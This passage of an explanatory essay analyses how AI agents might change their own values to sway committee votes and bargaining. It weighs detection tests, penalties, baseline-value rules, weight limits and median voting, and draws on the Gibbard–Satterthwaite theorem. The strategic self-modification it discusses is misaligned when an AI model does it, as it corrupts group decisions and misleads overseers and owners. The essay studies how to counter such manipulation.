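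An overseer who permanently excluded agents on evidence that is right 14% of the time would exclude about six innocent agents for every guilty one. That would be worthwhile only if leaving one altered agent in place did more harm than excluding six innocent ones. A fine has the further problem that the agent's owner would pay it, and the owner may have known nothing about the change.

A large enough penalty could deter agents from altering their values, but the test would still flag innocent ones. X gains 0.4 by its old values when it lowers its score for Q. With a penalty of size F, an altered agent loses 0.8F on average and an innocent one loses 0.1F. To make changing unprofitable, 0.7F must be more than 0.4, which means F must be above about 0.57. If the penalty works and no agent alters its values, the test would still flag 100 of the 1,000 agents, all of them innocent.

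A milder response is to give the agent's baseline version the current papers and count its scores in place of the agent's own for that one vote. This removes what X gained. If the test catches X 80% of the time, X's expected gain falls from 0.4 to 0.08, which may be less than X loses by changing its values. An innocent agent loses only the effect of honest changes in its values since the baseline. Such weak evidence can justify this response and a closer examination, but any longer-lasting measure should wait for evidence of who made the change and why.

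### Rules that need less detection

The overseer could skip testing for guilt and have the committee always count the values that each agent held on a date before it could have known the rule. Agents would then gain nothing by changing their values later. The present agents could still influence the result by writing some of the papers that the saved earlier copies of the agents read.

This works less well in bargaining, where every party has to consent to the outcome. Suppose A would have accepted a third of the resource before it changed its values, but now refuses anything below half. A mediator can work out a division from A's old values, but A will walk away unless somebody can bind it to that division.

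Limiting each member's weight reduces the effect that a change in its values can have on the vote. In the vote among P, Q and R, the other two members give Q a combined lead of 0.9 points over P. If X's scores have weight w, X reduces that lead by 0.4w before its change and by w after it. The change therefore alters the winner only if the lead is between 0.4w and w. With full weight, the range is 0.4 to 1, which includes 0.9. With half weight, the range is 0.2 to 0.5, so Q still wins after X's change, by 1.6 to 1.2.

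The limit also makes X's honest opinions count for less. It fails if an owner can send several agents, because two copies of X with half weight each have the same combined weight as one X without the limit. A committee would have to apply the limit to all agents that share an owner, and preferably to all that run on the same model, since copies of one model may change in the same way.

A more ambitious idea came up in a 2009 online discussion about bargaining between self-modifying AIs. One participant noticed that under a proposed rule, an agent could gain bargaining power by changing itself to value its favourite outcome less. Another suggested looking at a "prior" utility function from which the agent had chosen its present one, which is close to the idea of a baseline. The participant who had proposed the rule replied that such manipulation is common in games where the players' interests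 partly coincide, and doubted that anyone could prevent it.

A third answer was to build the manipulation into the rule. The new rule would first compute how the players would want to modify their utility functions under the old rule, then apply the old rule to those modified functions. The players would then have no reason to modify themselves. The participant who proposed this admitted that the new rule might lack some of the old rule's attractive properties, but argued that the old rule never really had them when players could modify themselves.

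This works for dividing one good under the Nash rule. Each agent does best by becoming as incautious as the rule permits, whatever the other does. If exponents can be at most 1, both agents would move to 1, so the new rule splits the good equally. Neither A nor B can then gain by changing its attitude to risk, but the rule no longer accounts for honest differences in caution.

The author objected that how one player wants to change usually depends on how the others change. In the vote, P wins if X lowers Q to 0, but Z, whose favourite is Q, can respond by lowering P from 0.7 to 0, and Q then wins again by 1.6 to 1. Any of the three options can also win in a situation where no member can gain by changing alone. If all three members came to value only R, for example, R would have 3 points. A member who changed back alone couldn't stop R from winning, since R would still have at least 2 points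 and no other option could have more than 1. The new rule would have to choose among such situations, and the proposal includes no way to do so.

### The limit on rules that nobody can manipulate

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no design can fully solve this problem for voting. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and members may rank the options in any order. Under every such rule, either one member is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or some member can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences.

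The theorem is about lying, but like the results on bargaining, it also applies to agents that actually adopt the values they would otherwise have pretended to hold. A rule that never rewards a change of values would never reward a lie either, so by the theorem it must be a dictatorship. This applies to the 2009 proposal too, because however much computing the new rule does, it still chooses a winner based on members' original values. If at least three options can win and nobody is a dictator, some member will sometimes gain by changing its values before the computation starts.

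The theorem establishes that such opportunities exist, but not how often they arise or whether an agent could recognise them. A committee can avoid them altogether by giving up one of the theorem's assumptions.

A group can use chance, as in the lottery that picks one member to decide alone, but the result is often worse. It can vote on only two options at a time, although using a series of such votes to choose among three or more options makes manipulation possible again. It can also charge members for their influence. Suppose scores stand for money and each member pays for the loss that its scores impose on the others. When X makes P win, the others' total falls from 1.6 to 0.7, so X would pay 0.9 for a gain of 0.4. Such payments require everyone to express their values in the same currency, and members who coordinate their changes can still get around them.

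When the decision is a single number, such as a budget, the committee can choose the middle proposal. Suppose five members want 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90 million, and each prefers budgets closer to its own figure. If the committee took the average, it would spend 53 million, and the member who wants 70 could raise that to 59 by changing its preference to 100. The middle proposal would still be 50 after that change. The member could move it only by changing its preference to less than 50, which would take the budget further from the 70 million it originally wanted.
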